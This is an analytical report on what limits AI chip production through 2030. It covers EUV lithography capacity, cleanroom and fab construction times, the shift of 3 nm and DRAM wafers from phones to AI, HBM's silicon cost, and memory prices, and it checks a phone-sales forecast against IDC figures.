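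TSMC matters more for AI, and it has called High-NA too expensive, according to an analyst on ASML's July call. ASML replied that High-NA will cost less than repeated exposures on standard machines once the technology is as mature. Adoption has been slow. SemiAnalysis reported in 2022 that ASML planned for 20 High-NA machines by 2027 or 2028, but ASML expected to sell only four or five in 2026. Even if each does the work of 2.4 standard machines, five would raise the ceiling by only about 3 gigawatts a year. High-NA will probably make little difference by 2030 unless TSMC changes its mind soon.

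### New AI chips on 7 nm lines

Fabs can make 7 nm chips without EUV, and many 7 nm production lines already exist. In the interview with Patel, the host asked why the industry could not design new AI chips for those lines. He pointed out that Nvidia's recent B100 is only about three times as fast as the 7 nm A100 from 2020 in the same number format. Some of that gain came from better design, which a new 7 nm chip could copy.

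Patel thinks this could happen if demand becomes extreme enough, but he expects 7 nm chips to be much worse than the comparison suggests. Large AI models run on many chips. The Chinese company DeepSeek, for example, served its model on groups of 160 chips. Data moves within a chip at tens of terabytes a second or more, between chips in the same rack at about one terabyte a second, and between racks at about a tenth of that. A 7 nm chip has room for less computing, so a model spreads over more chips and more of its data crosses the slower connections between them.

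As evidence, Patel compares two generations of Nvidia chips, Hopper and Blackwell. Blackwell has two or three times the raw computing power, but it can be about 20 times as fast when running a large model at a useful speed. The example also supports the host's case, because Patel says both generations use the same node, which means the gain came from design and networking rather than finer transistors. Patel accepts that designers could bring some of those improvements to 7 nm, but says others would be impossible there.

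Capacity at 7 nm is another limit. The host guessed that the world's 7 nm lines might make 150,000 wafers a month, or 1.8 million a year. If a gigawatt of chips took as many 7 nm wafers as a gigawatt of Rubin takes 3 nm wafers, these lines would supply about 33 gigawatts a year. Each gigawatt would provide less computing than a gigawatt of Rubin, and the lines would have no capacity left for the products they make now.

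Chips with 7 nm logic would still need EUV machines for their memory. A gigawatt of them with as much DRAM as Rubin would take about 1.5 EUV machines. Moving all logic to 7 nm would therefore save less than 60% of the EUV passes, and the chips would perform much worse and use much more electricity. Using 7 nm could add some computing when nothing better is available, but it cannot replace the newer nodes.

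### 3D DRAM

Memory accounts for about two-fifths of the EUV passes in Patel's calculation, so a better way to make DRAM could raise the ceiling. DRAM makers plan to stack memory cells in many layers on one wafer, as makers of NAND flash, the storage memory in phones and SSDs, already do. Each EUV pass would then yield far more bits. Doubling the bits per pass would raise the ceiling from 200 to about 250 gigawatts. Even if DRAM needed no EUV, the ceiling would be only about 340 gigawatts, because logic chips would still need it.

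Patel thinks 3D DRAM is very likely to arrive, but only at the end of this decade or early in the next. DRAM makers plan to shrink the flat cell by about a third first. They still expect to use EUV for 3D DRAM, because the stacked layers have to line up precisely. To switch, they will have to refit their fabs with many more deposition and etching machines, and fabs produce little during a refit. 3D DRAM is therefore unlikely to add much to the supply of AI memory by 2030.

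A few companies are working on particle accelerators that would make EUV light or X-rays for lithography. Patel thinks they could eventually disrupt the industry, but an accelerator is itself a huge and complicated machine. He thinks a simple replacement for EUV by 2030 is very unlikely.

### China's chipmaking without EUV

China must make its advanced chips with DUV machines because ASML sells it no EUV machines. DUV light cannot print the finest lines of a 7 nm chip close enough together in one exposure, so the fab splits the pattern over several masks and prints them one after another, a method called multi-patterning. Each extra exposure adds coating, etching and cleaning steps, and another chance to misalign the patterns.

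DRAM makers with access to EUV are replacing DUV multi-patterning with single EUV exposures because these cost less, ASML's Fouquet said in July, according to StatementDog. For the rest of the world, a return to DUV would also face a shortage of DUV machines. ASML already expects demand for its most advanced DUV machines to exceed supply in 2027 and 2028. If a fab could replace each of the 20 EUV passes on a 3 nm wafer with three DUV exposures, a gigawatt of Rubin would need 3.3 million extra DUV exposures for its 3 nm wafers alone.

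China's chipmakers still depend on ASML. Patel said in March 2026 that all of their 7 nm and 14 nm production uses ASML's DUV machines. ASML expects China to provide about 20% of its 2026 sales, or around €9 billion, mostly because of demand for mainstream logic chips, not the most advanced ones.

To make up for the older node, Huawei has put two chips in one package for its Ascend AI processors, although designers can do the same with 3 nm chips. The Chinese start-up DFSX stacks memory on a 14 nm chip and claims the result can compete with 4 nm designs at running AI models, according to Live in the Future. These methods have not yet closed the gap in scale. Patel says China is adding computing for its AI labs much more slowly than the United States. He expects OpenAI and Anthropic to have ten gigawatts each by the end of 2027.

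Patel is confident that China will make its own DUV machines by 2030 without foreign parts. He guesses that it could build about 100 a year by then, but says this number is very uncertain. ASML already sells several hundred a year. Some Chinese machines still use Japanese lenses and stages, so their makers first have to learn to build those parts.

He also expects China to have working EUV machines by 2030, but not to produce them in quantity. ASML had EUV working in the early 2010s and needed another five to seven years to make it reliable enough for mass production. At the same pace, a Chinese machine that first works in the late 2020s would reach mass production in the early or mid-2030s. China may be faster, because it knows the method works and is putting more engineers and money into it. Even so, most of its AI chips in 2030 will probably come from DUV machines.

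## Cleanroom space: why a new chip factory takes years

EUV machines will probably start to limit AI computing in 2028 or 2029, but in 2026 chipmakers already had too little cleanroom space for more tools. In March, Chiam, Xie and Wang (2026) reported in *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* that TSMC could not add 3 nm production until it had built more cleanroom space, and that memory makers were in the same position. A fab usually takes at least two years to build, so the space available in 2026 depended on what chipmakers had decided by about 2024. Memory makers were just coming out of a deep slump at the time and had started few new buildings.

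### What a cleanroom has to do

A speck of dust too small to see can ruin a chip if it lands on the circuit pattern. Fans in the cleanroom's ceiling push filtered air straight down. The air carries particles out through holes in the floor, and the fans then recirculate it. Temperature and humidity have to stay almost constant. A wafer expands if it warms slightly, and its next pattern then no longer lines up with the layers beneath. Pumps, pipes and the equipment that treats exhaust gases usually fill a separate floor below the cleanroom.

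Vibration from traffic can also spoil the patterns. *No Permits, No Fabs* (VerWey, 2021), a study for a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that fabs need large plots away from motorways, airports and railways, in areas with few earthquakes. Taiwan and Japan make large numbers of chips despite their earthquakes, so engineers can evidently work around the earthquake risk.

VerWey cites an estimate that a modern fab uses about 19 million litres of water a day. The fab has to purify the water used to rinse wafers, because minerals would leave a residue. A leading fab can use as much electricity as 50,000 homes, or around 60 megawatts if the homes are American. That is far less than a gigawatt datacentre uses, but the supply must not fail. When the Texas grid broke down in February 2021, chip factories there stopped for several weeks, and Samsung alone lost over $270 million.

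The fab also needs a constant supply of very pure gases and chemicals. Cleanroom Technology's *SK Hynix Yongin fab enters cleanroom fit-out* describes the chemical system in a new South Korean fab. The system stores the chemicals centrally, and boxes of valves divide the flow among the production tools. The supply agreement is worth only about $36 million, but the fab could not run without such a system.

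### From permit to full production

The owner first needs permits. In the United States, state, local and federal agencies review a proposed fab before building starts, according to CSIS's *Streamlining the Permitting Process for Fab Construction*. State and local governments grant most of the environmental permits.

Builders then put up the shell (the frame, walls and roof). During fit-out, they add the fans, filters and pipes that turn the shell into a cleanroom. Next, the owner installs the tools and connects each one to power, water, gases and exhaust. A single EUV machine arrives in 40 freight containers on 20 trucks and three cargo planes, according to ASML figures cited by VerWey.

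The fab then goes through qualification, in which engineers run test wafers until the tools give the same result every time, and customers test the finished chips. After that, the fab raises its yield, the share of chips on each wafer that work. A fab that processes 20,000 wafers a month at a 50% yield supplies only as many working chips as 10,000 perfect wafers would.

SK Hynix's fab at Yongin, south of Seoul, shows how long these steps take. The city approved construction on February 21, 2025, and work began three days later, ahead of the planned March start, according to Asia Business Daily's *SK Hynix Breaks Ground on Phase 1 Fab at Yongin Cluster*. *골조 끝낸 SK하이닉스 용인 1기 팹, 내년 4분기 첫 양산…'트리니티팹'도 베일 벗었다* (이, 2026) reported in November that the first part of the fab was 85% complete, with its frame finished. The dates for tool installation come from the market research firm TrendForce.

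| Stage at Yongin | Date | Months after construction began |
|---|---|---|
| Construction begins | February 2025 | 0 |
| Frame finished | by mid-November 2026 | 21 |
| First cleanroom opens | February 2027 (planned) | 24 |
| Tool installation speeds up | March–April 2027 (planned) | 25–26 |
| First production wafers | last quarter of 2027 (planned) | 32–34 |

The first cleanroom came only three months after the frame was finished, so the builders must have started fitting it out while the frame was still going up. The tools then take another eight to ten months to start producing wafers for sale.

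Full production takes even longer. In January 2026, Reuters' *SK Hynix speeds up new chip fab opening to meet memory demand* reported that SK Hynix would start its first wafers at another fab, M15X in Cheongju, in February. The trade outlet SemiMedia puts full-scale production there in 2027, roughly one to two years after the first wafers.

### Construction times by country

VerWey examined about 635 fabs built on new sites between 1990 and 2020. They took an average of 682 days, a little under two years, to go from the start of construction to the start of production.

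| Place | Average days, 1990–2020 | Average days, 2010–2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | 584 | no figure |
| South Korea | 620 | no figure |
| Taiwan | 654 | 642 |
| China | 701 | 675 |
| Americas | 736 | 918 (United States only) |

The American average rose by 38%, from 665 days in the 1990s, when Taiwan's was 610, to 918 days two decades later. VerWey attributes part of the difference to American permits. The count starts when construction does, so only permits needed after that point could have added to it. Lost experience is another possible cause, since the number of new American fabs fell from 55 in the 1990s to 22 in the 2010s.

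The averages include both small and large fabs. Taiwan had only four fabs with capacity for at least 100,000 wafers a month, and they averaged 731 days, almost as long as the average fab in the Americas. South Korea's fabs of that size averaged 664 days, and the United States built none that large.

Recent fabs have taken longer than these averages. TSMC's first Arizona fab took about three and a half years from the start of construction in April 2021 to volume production in late 2024. That is twice the Taiwanese average for the 2010s, which fits the claim in Tom's Hardware's *Building a chipmaking fab in the US costs twice as much* that an American fab takes twice as long to build. Micron broke ground for its first New York fab in January 2026 and does not expect wafers from it until 2030. The Yongin fab will take about 950 to 1,040 days, compared with the South Korean average of 620.

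A new chip factory takes years partly because of its size. SK Hynix's Yongin fab will have three stacked production floors, where fabs normally have one (Han, 2026, *SK Hynix races to open Yongin triple-deck fab in 2027*). For a large fab that breaks ground now, three years to the first wafers is a more realistic estimate than two, and an American one can take four.

### The 2023 slump and the shortage of 2026

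Memory demand and prices collapsed in 2023, and memory makers suffered huge losses (Bryant 2026, *Micron's Huge Profits Are a Guarantee of Trouble*). They cut back on new buildings. Samsung stopped work on P5, its next fab in Pyeongtaek, in early 2024 and resumed it only in late 2025. A fab begun in 2023 could have been producing memory by 2026. By the time AI had made new fabs look profitable again, it was too late to open a large one before 2027.

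TSMC had less reason to stop, because it makes logic chips and the slump hit memory chips hardest. It was still slow to expand. The AI boom began in late 2022, but Chiam and colleagues point out that TSMC's capital spending did not pass its earlier peak until 2025. They expected TSMC to be unable to fully meet demand for another two years, until about March 2028.

Micron's forecasts for memory supply became gloomier during 2026. In Micron's *Fiscal Q2 2026 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2026), from March, chief executive Sanjay Mehrotra said cleanroom constraints and slow construction were among the reasons the industry's DRAM output, measured in bits, would grow by only a little over 20% that year. He expected supply to stay tight beyond 2026. In the June call, transcribed in AllMind's *Q3 2026 Micron Technology Inc Earnings Call*, he extended this to "beyond calendar 2027" and said new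 fabs were slow because of long construction times, a shortage of skilled tradespeople, permits and the need for more energy infrastructure. In October, Evertiq's *Memory boom* (2026) reported that Micron could not see when supply would catch up, even counting the cleanrooms planned across the industry.

Micron profits from scarcity, so it has an interest in such forecasts, but it is also spending its own money on them. In March, it expected its construction spending to grow faster than its equipment spending in both fiscal 2026 and fiscal 2027, and gave its need for cleanroom space as the reason. If it had spare cleanroom space, it would buy equipment instead. Construction spending alone would rise by over $10 billion in fiscal 2027.

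Newer generations of DRAM make the problem worse. DRAM makers used to get much of their growth by shrinking the memory cells, which puts more bits on each wafer. Mehrotra said in June that each new generation now adds fewer bits, while the process becomes more complex. Extra process steps usually need extra tools, which take up floor space. If a new generation fits 10% more bits on a wafer but needs 10% more space per wafer, the same cleanroom produces no more memory. HBM also takes more wafers per bit than ordinary DRAM, so its growing share adds to the need for space.

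EUV can free up some cleanroom space, because DUV multi-patterning needs more tools to make the same layers. Micron plans to use more EUV in its next generation of DRAM and cites better use of cleanroom space as one reason.

### What the new fabs will add

Chipmakers brought several projects forward during 2026, but mostly by months.

| Project | Current plan | Earlier plan | What it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
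| SK Hynix, Yongin 1 | first cleanroom February 2027, first production wafers late 2027 | first cleanroom May 2027 | about 20,000 wafers a month at first; six cleanrooms in the end |
| Micron, Idaho 1 | first wafers mid-2027 | second half of 2027 | new DRAM fab |
| Micron, Tongluo (bought) | shipments mid-2027 | about a quarter later | 28,000 square metres |
| Micron, Idaho 2 | first wafers late 2028 | no change found | new DRAM fab |
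| SK Hynix, Yongin 2 | cleanroom 2029 | no change found | DRAM fab spanning 1.1 million square metres |
| Samsung, second P5 fab | construction from July 2026 | construction from early 2027 | last production line at Pyeongtaek |
| Micron, New York 1 | first wafers 2030 | no change found | new DRAM fab |

In its first months, Yongin's new cleanroom would add little to the world's memory supply. Its first 20,000 wafers a month would be 240,000 a year. At Patel's 170,000 DRAM wafers per gigawatt, that is enough memory for about 1.4 gigawatts of Rubin chips a year, if all of it went to AI. The 20,000 wafers are less than 4% of the 550,000 a month that SK Hynix expects to make once M15X is at full production, according to SemiMedia.

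SK Hynix will build the rest of Yongin in stages. The first fab will have two shells and six cleanrooms, according to the company. In February 2026 it committed another 21.6 trillion won ($15 billion) for five of those cleanrooms. Argus Media's *S Korea's SK Hynix invests $15bn in semiconductor plant* (2026) reports that this spending will run until the end of 2030, so the last of the six may add little before then. In August the board approved a second Yongin fab for 35.2 trillion won, along with a fab in Cheongju called M17, according to TrendForce's *Memory Giants Race Ahead* (2026).

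Borecraft's *Samsung expands DRAM production capacity*, which draws on the Seoul Economic Daily, reports that Samsung also accelerated the cleanroom and piping work in P5 and then, in May, moved up the start of a twin fab beside it by six months. The two fabs will cost more than 160 trillion won. The six-month gain is the largest in the table, but the twin fab will probably not produce chips before 2029.

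Micron's date for Idaho 1 moved less. In September 2025, Micron expected the first wafers in the second half of 2027, and by March 2026 it was aiming for mid-2027. It kept to that date in June and October. At Yongin, SK Hynix saved three months out of 27 while memory prices were very high. Once a fab is under construction, extra money can speed it up only a little.

### Buying a fab, converting old lines and building shells early

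Micron saved more time by buying an existing fab. In March 2026 it completed its purchase of a site in Tongluo, Taiwan, from the chipmaker Powerchip, with a cleanroom of 300,000 square feet (28,000 square metres). It expects to ship meaningful quantities of memory from there in mid-2027, about 15 months after the purchase. In March 2026 Micron was also preparing the ground for Idaho 2, which will not produce its first wafers until late 2028, about 33 months later and around a year and a half after Tongluo's first meaningful shipments.

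The purchase, however, transferred existing cleanroom space from Powerchip to Micron without adding to the world's supply. AI benefits only if the products Powerchip could have made there matter less to it than Micron's. Few suitable fabs are for sale. Micron is now adding space at Tongluo, where by June it had started work on a second cleanroom of similar size that will be able to hold EUV machines.

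Memory makers can also convert lines they already own, and some have switched cleanroom space from NAND flash to DRAM. This slows the growth of NAND production, but AI datacentres also need NAND for storage. In March, Micron said NAND demand was already far above what it could supply.

TSMC has freed some space without converting whole lines by moving certain process layers to other fabs, so that wafers spend less time in the crowded 3 nm halls. Chiam and colleagues expected the 3 nm lines to run at more than 100% of their nominal capacity in the second half of 2026. This can only help once, because lines that are already full can produce little more.

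For the longer term, SK Hynix and Samsung are building factory shells before they need them, an approach Samsung calls "Shell First". SK Hynix's finance chief said in October 2026 that the company would bring forward construction of its new buildings but open the cleanrooms in stages (정 and 황, 2026, *SK하닉 "신규 팹 건설 일정 앞당겨…클린룸, 단계별 오픈"*).

Building a fab's shell early lets a company respond faster if demand grows, while committing only part of the fab's cost. VerWey estimates that the shell makes up 20–40% of the cost of a new fab, and most of the rest goes to tools. Suppose a fab costs $20 billion, including $6 billion for the shell. A company that builds the shell early risks $6 billion if demand doesn't grow, and can decide later whether to spend the other $14 billion. If demand does grow, the company could probably make its first wafers within 12 to 18 months instead of almost three years.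 Memory makers could have responded to the AI boom a year or more sooner if they had built shells in 2023, but they were losing money then and could hardly have afforded empty buildings.

Memory makers are richer now, and customers are sharing the risk. By October 2026, Micron had signed 26 agreements under which customers must pay for agreed volumes whether or not they take them. The customers had committed $32 billion, mostly as cash deposits, according to Evertiq. SK Hynix has long-term agreements for more than half of its capacity in 2027 and 2028 (Nam, 2026, *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil*).

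These contracts protect fabs that open soon much better than fabs that open later. Most of Micron's agreements end in 2030, the year its New York fab is due to produce its first wafers. To build a fab that opens that late, Micron still has to bet on demand in the 2030s, and memory makers lost that kind of bet in 2023.

### Could a newcomer build faster?

In November 2025, Elon Musk told Tesla's shareholders that the company would probably have to build its own enormous chip factory, which he called Terafab. The idea is a useful test of how much a determined outsider could shorten a fab's lead time. Musk's companies have a record of building quickly, and a fab's shell is a construction project like others, though unusually demanding.

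Suppose Musk's builders took half as long as SK Hynix's to open a first cleanroom, 12 months instead of 24. If the remaining steps took as long as at Yongin, the first production wafers would come after 20 to 22 months instead of 32 to 34. That would be very fast for the United States but close to the average for South Korea between 1990 and 2020.

But SK Hynix will bring a working process to Yongin, along with engineers who have started up many fabs, and a newcomer has neither. At Tongluo, where the cleanroom already existed, Micron still needed about 15 months to ship in quantity, even though it has made memory for decades. A newcomer would need longer, probably by years.

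The process is so hard because small error rates compound over many steps. If a chip goes through 1,000 steps and each step independently ruins one chip in 1,000, about 37% of chips survive (0.999 multiplied by itself 1,000 times). If each step ruins only one in 10,000, about 90% survive. Real processes have thousands of steps, so the fab has to find and remove very rare faults all along the line. Engineers do this by running wafers, measuring them and changing the settings. Each round takes weeks or months because a wafer needs that long to pass through the fab.

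A newcomer could license a process from an established chipmaker or build the fab with one. That would remove much of the delay, but the partner would have to spare experienced engineers from its own new fabs. The newcomer would also need EUV machines for the most advanced chips, and by July 2026 ASML had orders for almost all the machines it could make in 2027. Terafab could therefore have a finished building well before it has competitive chips. If it follows this pattern, it will add little to the supply of AI chips by 2030, even if the fab is built in record time.

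### When space stops being the limit

Most forecasts put the first real relief in 2028. In June, Mehrotra expected the industry's supply to improve gradually that year, and in September Liang (2026), in *Micron*, reported that meaningful new memory supply might not begin to arrive before then. These forecasts fit the construction dates, since Idaho 1 and Yongin both produce their first wafers in 2027 and each then needs a year or more to reach full output.

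Buyers may not notice the improvement. Evertiq reports that Micron expects the industry's DRAM output to grow by a little over 20% in both 2027 and 2028, about the same rate as in 2026. The new fabs will therefore only keep growth from slowing at first. Micron expects the market to become even tighter in those two years, and SK Hynix expects the memory shortage to last through 2030.

However, a shortage of memory is different from a shortage of cleanrooms. Idaho 2 and Micron's expansion in Japan are due to start production in the second half of 2028, and the second Yongin fab should have its first cleanroom in 2029. Together with the later cleanrooms at Yongin 1, they will add far more floor space than the industry could open in 2026 or 2027. The two-year period that Chiam and colleagues give for TSMC also ends in 2028.

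Cleanroom space will therefore probably stop being the main limit on logic wafers during 2028 and on memory in 2028 or 2029. By then EUV machines will probably be scarcer than space, so some new cleanrooms may open with fewer machines than they can hold.

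## Logic and memory wafers: taking capacity from phones and computers

Chipmakers will open few large new cleanrooms before 2028, but AI chip output has grown much faster than the fabs, partly because AI companies have taken over wafers that used to go into phones and computers. Apple still used most of TSMC's 3 nm capacity in 2025, according to Patel, but AI will probably use more than four-fifths of it in 2027.

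Capacity can be taken from phones and computers only once. Suppose a chipmaker produces 100 wafers a month, 20 of them for AI. If it expands output by 20% and raises AI's share to 60%, AI gets 72 wafers, 3.6 times as many as before. A year later the chipmaker expands by another 20%, to 144 wafers. Even if all of them go to AI, AI's supply only doubles. After that, AI's supply can grow no faster than the chipmaker's total output.

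### Who uses TSMC's 3 nm wafers

TSMC could make 160,000–175,000 3 nm wafers a month in the second quarter of 2026, according to TechNode's *TSMC 3nm capacity still tight, prices seen rising 15%* (2026), and customers still wanted more. *TSMC, AI 수요에 첨단 반도체 증산⋯美·日 생산도 확대* (정, 2026) describes the expansion plans that TSMC shared with its suppliers in September, based on Taiwanese press reports.

| Wafers a month | End of 2025 | End of 2026 | Mid-2027 |
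|---|---|---|---|
| 3 nm | 120,000–130,000 | 180,000 | 210,000 |
| 2 nm | no figure | 90,000 | 110,000 |

The table's starting figure is uncertain. Epoch AI's estimate for the last quarter of 2025 works out to almost 150,000 wafers a month, so growth since then may have been slower than the table shows.

Demand for 3 nm rose suddenly because the main AI chip designers all moved to it at about the same time. Google's TPU came first, in 2025. Amazon's Trainium3 and Nvidia's Rubin followed in 2026, and Nvidia also uses 3 nm for the processors and network chips that go with Rubin. Chiam and colleagues estimate AI's share of 3 nm output at just under 60% in 2026 and 86% in 2027. Combining these shares with planned capacity gives a rough idea of how much capacity AI gains from the shift.

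| 3 nm wafers | 2026 | 2027 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 1.9 million | 2.4 million | +25% |
| For AI | 1.1 million | 2.1 million | +90% |
| For everything else | 0.8 million | 0.3 million | –60% |

The supply of 3 nm wafers for AI nearly doubles, while the total 3 nm supply grows by a quarter. At 55,000 wafers per gigawatt, 2.1 million wafers are enough for about 37 gigawatts of Rubin. But the total supply of AI logic grows by less than 90%, because Nvidia is moving to 3 nm from a version of the 5 nm node. Its Blackwell chips, which still outsold Rubin in 2026, use the older node.

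By 2028 most of this gain will be gone. Going from 86% of the wafers to 100% would give AI only 16% more.

Phone chips still used about 437,000 wafers at 3 nm in 2026, by Chiam and colleagues' count. They calculate that a quarter of these wafers would make 700,000 more Rubin GPUs or 1.5 million more TPUs. The Rubin GPUs would amount to about two gigawatts of computing capacity, and using all of the phone wafers would provide about eight gigawatts. The capacity left in phones and PCs was small compared with what AI would need in the following years, though Patel exaggerated in saying in March that there was none left to take.

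AI companies can take capacity from phone chips a second time at 2 nm, where many of those chips have moved. Patel expects Apple to use most of TSMC's 2 nm wafers in 2026, about half in 2027 and far fewer after that.

### New fabs, converted lines and TSMC's spending

TSMC normally stops adding capacity to a node once it reaches its target. It has made an exception for 3 nm, and in October it added a fourth fab to the three it had planned, according to 张 (2026), in *台积电法说会*.

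| New 3 nm fab | Planned volume production |
|---|---|
| Tainan, Taiwan | first half of 2027 |
| Arizona, second fab | third quarter of 2027 |
| Tainan, additional fab | first half of 2028 |
| Japan, second fab | 2028 |

TSMC is also converting 5 nm tools in Taiwan to 3 nm. This is quicker than building a fab, but a converted line makes fewer wafers because each 3 nm wafer needs more EUV passes. Machines that could process 100 wafers at 5 nm can process only 50 to 70 at 3 nm. The conversion also reduces 5 nm output, which matters less for AI as Nvidia moves from Blackwell to Rubin, which is made at 3 nm.

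In July, TSMC raised its capital spending plan for 2026 from $52–56 billion to $60–64 billion, according to the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). About 70–80% of this, or $42–51 billion, will go to its advanced nodes. The interviewer in Patel's podcast put TSMC's 2025 spending at about $40 billion, so the new plan would raise spending by roughly half. TSMC left the plan unchanged in October. For 2027, 张 reports an average analyst forecast of $75 billion, with Goldman Sachs at $85 billion and UBS at $90 billion. These forecasts are about 20–45% above the 2026 plan.

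Much of this money will take years to produce wafers because new fabs are slow to build. A fab started in 2026 will produce few wafers before 2029, although tools for nearly finished fabs, such as the second one in Arizona, will add capacity sooner. In July, TSMC also promised another $100 billion for Arizona, but its chief executive, C.C. Wei, gave no firm schedule and said the pace would depend on the market.

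TSMC is still somewhat cautious about demand. Wei told analysts that he believed what each customer told him, but that "all the truth together is not a truth". Several AI companies may each expect to win the same business, so their combined orders can exceed what the market will buy. TSMC therefore checks whether its customers are building the datacentres for the chips they order. By October it had sent its own teams to inspect construction and power supply in the United States, and Wei said the cloud companies were well prepared.

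### How far Samsung and Intel can help

Samsung and Intel are the only other companies outside China that make chips at this level. Both have attracted customers who cannot get enough chips from TSMC. Samsung will share production of Tesla's AI5 and AI6 chips with TSMC, and will also make a new Nvidia chip for running AI models. The US government's support for Intel gives American chip designers a political reason to use it.

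Intel and Samsung's combined output will remain small next to TSMC's. Patel guessed that if the world lost Taiwan's fabs, they could supply 10 or perhaps 20 gigawatts of AI chips a year at the end of the decade. He expects hundreds of gigawatts a year with Taiwan included.

Switching is also slow. A designer cannot send a TSMC design to Samsung unchanged, because each chipmaker has its own transistors and layout rules. Wei said it takes about five years to choose a process, test chips on it, prepare capacity and reach high volume. He has an interest in making switching sound difficult, and a designer who already works with Samsung can move faster. But a company that first turned to Samsung or Intel because of the 2026 shortage will probably not get large volumes before 2029 or 2030.

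张 reports that TSMC is in talks with Musk's Terafab about using capacity there, on the condition that TSMC runs the fab.

### Why HBM takes three or four times the silicon

Chiam and colleagues estimate that a wafer yields about three times as many bits of ordinary DRAM as of HBM. They put the ratio at nearly four for HBM4, the generation that Rubin uses, and higher still for the next generation, HBM4E.

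A wafer of HBM holds less memory than a wafer of ordinary DRAM, partly because less of its area is available for memory cells. An HBM stack consists of 8, 12 or more thin DRAM chips on top of each other, with thousands of tiny vertical wires running through the silicon. These wires and the extra circuits that move data in and out quickly take up room that could hold memory cells.

Faults account for much of the rest. One bad chip or connection can ruin a whole stack. If each layer has a 98% chance of surviving the stacking, 85% of 8-layer stacks work but only 78% of 12-layer stacks. Nvidia also wants each data connection in HBM4 to run at about 11 gigabits a second, which memory makers struggle to achieve with acceptable yields. As an example with invented numbers, if an HBM chip holds half as many bits per square millimetre as ordinary DRAM and 70% of the chips end up in working stacks,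 each usable bit takes 1 / (0.5 × 0.7), or 2.9 times as much wafer area.

A memory maker therefore has to give up three or four gigabytes of ordinary DRAM to make one more gigabyte of HBM. A Rubin GPU has 288 gigabytes of HBM, which takes as much silicon as 860 to 1,150 gigabytes of ordinary DRAM. An iPhone has about 12 gigabytes, so the HBM for one GPU takes as much silicon as the memory for 72 to 96 iPhones.

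AI servers need ordinary DRAM as well. Each of Nvidia's new Vera processors comes with 1,536 gigabytes, three times as much as its predecessor, and serves two Rubin GPUs. Ordinary DRAM accounts for 40–47% of the wafers needed to make the memory for these three chips.

Memory makers could free only a limited amount of silicon by making less for consumers. Chiam and colleagues calculated that a 25% cut in consumer device shipments would free 7% of global DRAM demand in 2026, equal to nearly 80% of that year's HBM demand. But that comparison is in bits, and each bit of HBM takes as much wafer capacity as three or four of the freed bits, so the cut would supply only 20–27% of HBM demand. Even if people stopped buying phones, PCs and other consumer devices, the freed wafers would only about double the supply of HBM.

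Patel said consumer devices account for more than half of memory demand, whereas Chiam and colleagues' figures imply about 28% of DRAM. He may have been counting storage memory or more kinds of devices. On his figure, taking capacity from these devices could at most roughly triple HBM supply, and could do so only once.

### Why AI chips cannot simply use ordinary DRAM

If ordinary DRAM stores three or four times as many bits per wafer as HBM, AI companies could in principle ease the shortage by using it instead, but it feeds data to the chip more slowly.

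Memory connects to a logic chip along its edge, and the edge has limited room. An HBM4 stack takes up about 11 to 13 millimetres of it. The stack has 2,048 data connections, each making about 10 billion transfers a second, according to Patel. Dividing by eight converts bits to bytes:

HBM4: 2,048 × 10 billion / 8 ≈ 2.5 terabytes a second

DDR5, the current type of ordinary DRAM, fits only 64 or 128 connections into the same space, at up to about 8 billion transfers a second:

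DDR5: 128 × 8 billion / 8 ≈ 0.13 terabytes a second

HBM4 is about 20 times as fast, or 40 times with the narrower DDR5 connection.

An AI model has to reread much of its stored data to generate each new piece of text. Suppose a chip has to read 100 gigabytes at each step. This takes about 5 milliseconds with eight HBM4 stacks, which allows 200 steps a second, but about 100 milliseconds with DDR5 along the same edge of the chip, which allows only 10. With DDR5, the chip's expensive computing circuits are idle most of the time, and the shortage of logic wafers gets worse because each chip does less work.

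The interviewer suggested that AI agents working alone for hours could use slower memory, since nobody is waiting for each word. Patel replied that customers with the most valuable tasks would not want a job of a few hours to take a day. He said Anthropic could already run its models on the same HBM chips at about half the speed for a quarter or a fifth of the price, but does not offer this because too few customers want it. If computing becomes scarce enough, some customers may accept slower service, but they would probably start with slower settings on HBM chips, which lose far less speed than a switch to DDR5.

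### Memory prices

Memory prices rose as AI companies competed with phone and PC makers for the same wafers. According to Patel, the price of a gigabyte of DRAM had risen from about $3–4 to about $12 by March 2026. *Global Smartphone Shipments Fall 6.7% in Q2 2026* (Popal, Kaur and colleagues, July 2026) reported that memory costs were nearly four times as high as a year earlier. Patel agreed with an estimate that memory accounts for about 30% of the large cloud companies' capital spending in 2026.

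The rise in DRAM prices affects cheap phones most. At $12 a gigabyte, the DRAM in an iPhone costs Apple about $100 more than before, a tenth of the price of a $1,000 phone. A $150 phone with 4 gigabytes costs about $34 more to make, almost a quarter of its price, and its maker has a thinner margin to absorb the increase. IDC's *Smartphone Shipments Set for Record 16.7% Drop in 2026* (2026) forecast that the average phone would cost $581 in 2026, 27.6% more than the year before. Some of that increase comes from buyers of cheap phones leaving the market.

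High prices for ordinary DRAM have also weakened the incentive to make HBM. HBM used to earn memory makers more than ordinary DRAM, so they moved wafers to it. Chiam and colleagues found that by March 2026 ordinary DRAM earned about as much as HBM sold under existing contracts, and sometimes more. AI chip designers who want more HBM in 2027 will probably have to pay more for it, and every extra wafer used for HBM makes ordinary DRAM scarcer.

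### Patel's forecast for phones, checked against sales

In March 2026, Patel forecast that phone sales might fall to 800 million in 2026 and to 500–600 million in 2027. Popal and Jeronimo (2026), in *Worldwide Smartphone Market to Decline 13% in 2026*, had just forecast a much smaller decline for the market research firm IDC, to 1.1 billion phones. Their forecast implies that manufacturers shipped about 1.26 billion phones in 2025, so Patel's figure for 2026 would be a fall of 37%.

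Manufacturers shipped 277.5 million phones in the second quarter and 255.3 million in the third, according to IDC. To end the year at 800 million, they would have to ship only about 267 million in the first and fourth quarters combined, about half the third-quarter rate. Patel's forecast for 2026 was therefore much too low, and IDC's August forecast of just over a billion is far closer.

The decline is getting steeper, though. IDC's *Global Smartphone Shipments Drop Record High of 22% in Q3 2026* (2026) reports a 22% fall, compared with 6.7% in the second quarter. IDC had already lowered its forecast for the year twice, and it now expects no recovery before 2028. If sales fell by another 22% in 2027, manufacturers would ship about 820 million phones, roughly what Patel expected for 2026. His forecast of 500–600 million for 2027 looks unlikely, because it would require a fall of more than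 40% in one year.

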